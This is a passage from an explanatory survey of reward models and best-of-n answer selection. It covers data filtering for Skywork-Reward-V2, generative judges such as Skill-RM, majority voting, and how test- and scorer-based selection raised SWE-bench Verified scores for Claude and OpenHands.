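The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. A pair kept its existing label if the reward model agreed with it. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. The team also trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified data and used it as a further check. This filtering saves a great deal of labelling, but it tends to keep pairs whose labels the reward models already agree with, so it may preserve any mistaken preference the models share.

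The researchers used the first of the eight rounds to test what each source of labels added. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score over several benchmarks by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering them with human annotators raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar examples with human labels raised the score by 0.9 points over using the language models alone, at little extra cost.

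Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers helped much less, raising the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Each version of the test used a different set of pairs, which alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so this gain may not be real. Giving annotators AI-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needed brought the score to 72.1, and the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, brought it to 74.2. Most of the benefit of human labels therefore came from careful checking with AI help, not from first impressions. The tests cover only one round, so they can't show how much the human labels contributed to the final models.

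Data quality mattered more than quantity. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not produce a better reward model. Training on about 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the data at that point, was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The larger, cleaner dataset also seems to have reduced the bias toward length and formatting found in earlier reward models. RM-Bench includes hard pairs in which the worse answer has the more impressive style. INF-ORM was right on 54.0% of these, barely better than guessing, while Skywork-Reward-V2 was right on 86.5%. The experimental version, which also learned from rejected pairs after the team had swapped the winner and the loser, reached 93.5%. This suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. The Skywork models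 still had the highest scores in the RM-Bench comparison that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduced in September 2026.

### Reward models that write before they judge

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment, for example by working through a calculation, and then gives a verdict. Best-of-n selection requires turning these verdicts into a choice. One way is to score each answer by the probability the model gives to the word or symbol for its verdict, which is the baseline method in *RRC* (2026). Another is to ask the model for a rating from 1 to 10, but Malik and colleagues found that language models often gave several of the four answers the same rating. The model can also compare answers directly, two or more at a time.

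Writing out its reasoning helps a judge most when it has to work out which answer is correct. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively right, Liu and colleagues report 74.8% accuracy for OpenAI's o3-mini when it reasons briefly and 86.2% when it reasons at length. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 80.0% without writing anything. The long-reasoning version of o3-mini judged every programming pair correctly, compared with 78.6% for Skywork. Skywork scored higher on knowledge questions, 76.6% to 67.5%, because reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. Newer language models have replaced o3-mini, so the best judges may now do better.

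Skill-RM, which Chen and colleagues developed at Alibaba and several universities, gives a language-model judge a written procedure and a library of resources such as checklists, scoring criteria and a program that runs code. The judge decides which resources a question needs, records evidence for each criterion, then gives its verdict. With Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, Skill-RM raised the average score over three benchmarks from 83.9 to 86.2. Pasting the resources into the prompt without the procedure lowered the average to 81.0, so extra material can make a judge perform worse if it has no instructions for using it.

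Chen and colleagues selected the best of 10 answers by a knockout in which the judge compared two at a time. On grade-school mathematics, Skill-RM chose a right answer for 97.8% of problems and the plain judge for 97.7%. At least one of the ten answers was right for 97.9%, so neither could have done much better. Skill-RM had a clearer advantage over both the plain judge and a Skywork reward model in following instructions and in short programming tasks. On harder programming tasks it gained little, although the candidates included many right answers that it did not choose.

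The drawback is the amount of computation, which Chen and colleagues list among the system's limitations. Suppose each answer is 500 tokens long and the judge generates 1,000 tokens per comparison. For best-of-64, the base model generates 32,000 tokens and the judge generates 63,000 over 63 comparisons, about twice as many. An ordinary reward model generates no text and processes each answer once. A developer could use an ordinary reward model to reduce the 64 answers to four, then have the judge compare those using 3,000 tokens. The final choice would be more careful, but the judge would never see an answer that the reward model had scored too low to make the final four.

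### Scorers, votes and tests in the laboratories

AI companies report their use of parallel samples mainly in the notes to benchmark results. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gives a fuller account of experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers sampled many independent lines of reasoning for each question and chose among them with a learned scoring model or by majority vote. With a scoring model and computation equivalent to 256 samples, Claude scored 84.8% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Using the scoring model continued to improve results beyond the point where majority voting stopped helping. Anthropic did not offer this selection method in the model it released.

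Majority voting returns the answer that appears most often, so it needs no preference model or training. It works for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where two samples can give the same answer, but it can't choose among 64 different essays. It also fails when the most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win, though a good scorer could still pick the right one.

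Programmers can also run tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python projects, and a solution counts if it passes hidden tests. Brand and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, call it one of the best public tests of coding agents but note that it consists mostly of simple bug fixes in well-known projects. Several developers reported results in 2025 for a single attempt and for selection among several:

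| System | One attempt | With selection | Method of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | Internal scoring model |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | Internal scoring model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | Existing tests, then internal scoring model |
| OpenHands | 60.6% | 66.4% | Tests, then a trained critic |

The Claude 4 scores appear in Beebom's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark*. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic says in its announcement that it sampled several attempts in parallel, threw out those that broke the project's visible tests, and used the scoring model to choose among the rest. These tests check that old features still work, so an attempt can pass them without fixing the bug, and several attempts usually remain. Selection removed about a fifth of Sonnet 4.5's failures, but Anthropic does not report how much of this came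 from the tests and how much from the scorer.

Anthropic also doesn't disclose the number of attempts or what the scoring model learned from. It may have learned from human preferences, from records of which past attempts passed their tests, or from both. If it learned only from test results, it is not a preference model, although it is used the same way. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* calls it arguably misleading that the Claude 4 announcement reported scores from a version of the model that users couldn't access.

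OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, made five attempts per problem. The team dropped attempts that failed regression tests or tests written to reproduce the bug, then returned the remaining attempt that its trained critic scored highest. According to OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, the critic chose better than an existing language model with suitable instructions.

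Answers can also be selected without a trained scorer. *CodeMonkeys* (2025), from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, used a language model to write ten solutions to each problem, along with tests for them. The three solutions that passed the most tests went to a final round, in which the model ran further tests and chose one. This solved 57.4% of the problems for about $2,300 in total. The same selection method, applied to solutions from several other leading systems, solved 66.2%, more than any of those systems alone. Tests written by a model can be wrong, so a solution that passes them may still be incorrect.

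Formal mathematics has the most reliable check, because a program can verify every step of a proof. A system can keep sampling until a proof passes, and a larger n can't lead to over-optimization as long as the checker is sound and the formal statement matches the intended one. Advice, essays and conversation have no such check, and majority voting doesn't work for them either, so selection has to rely on learned scorers or written judgements.
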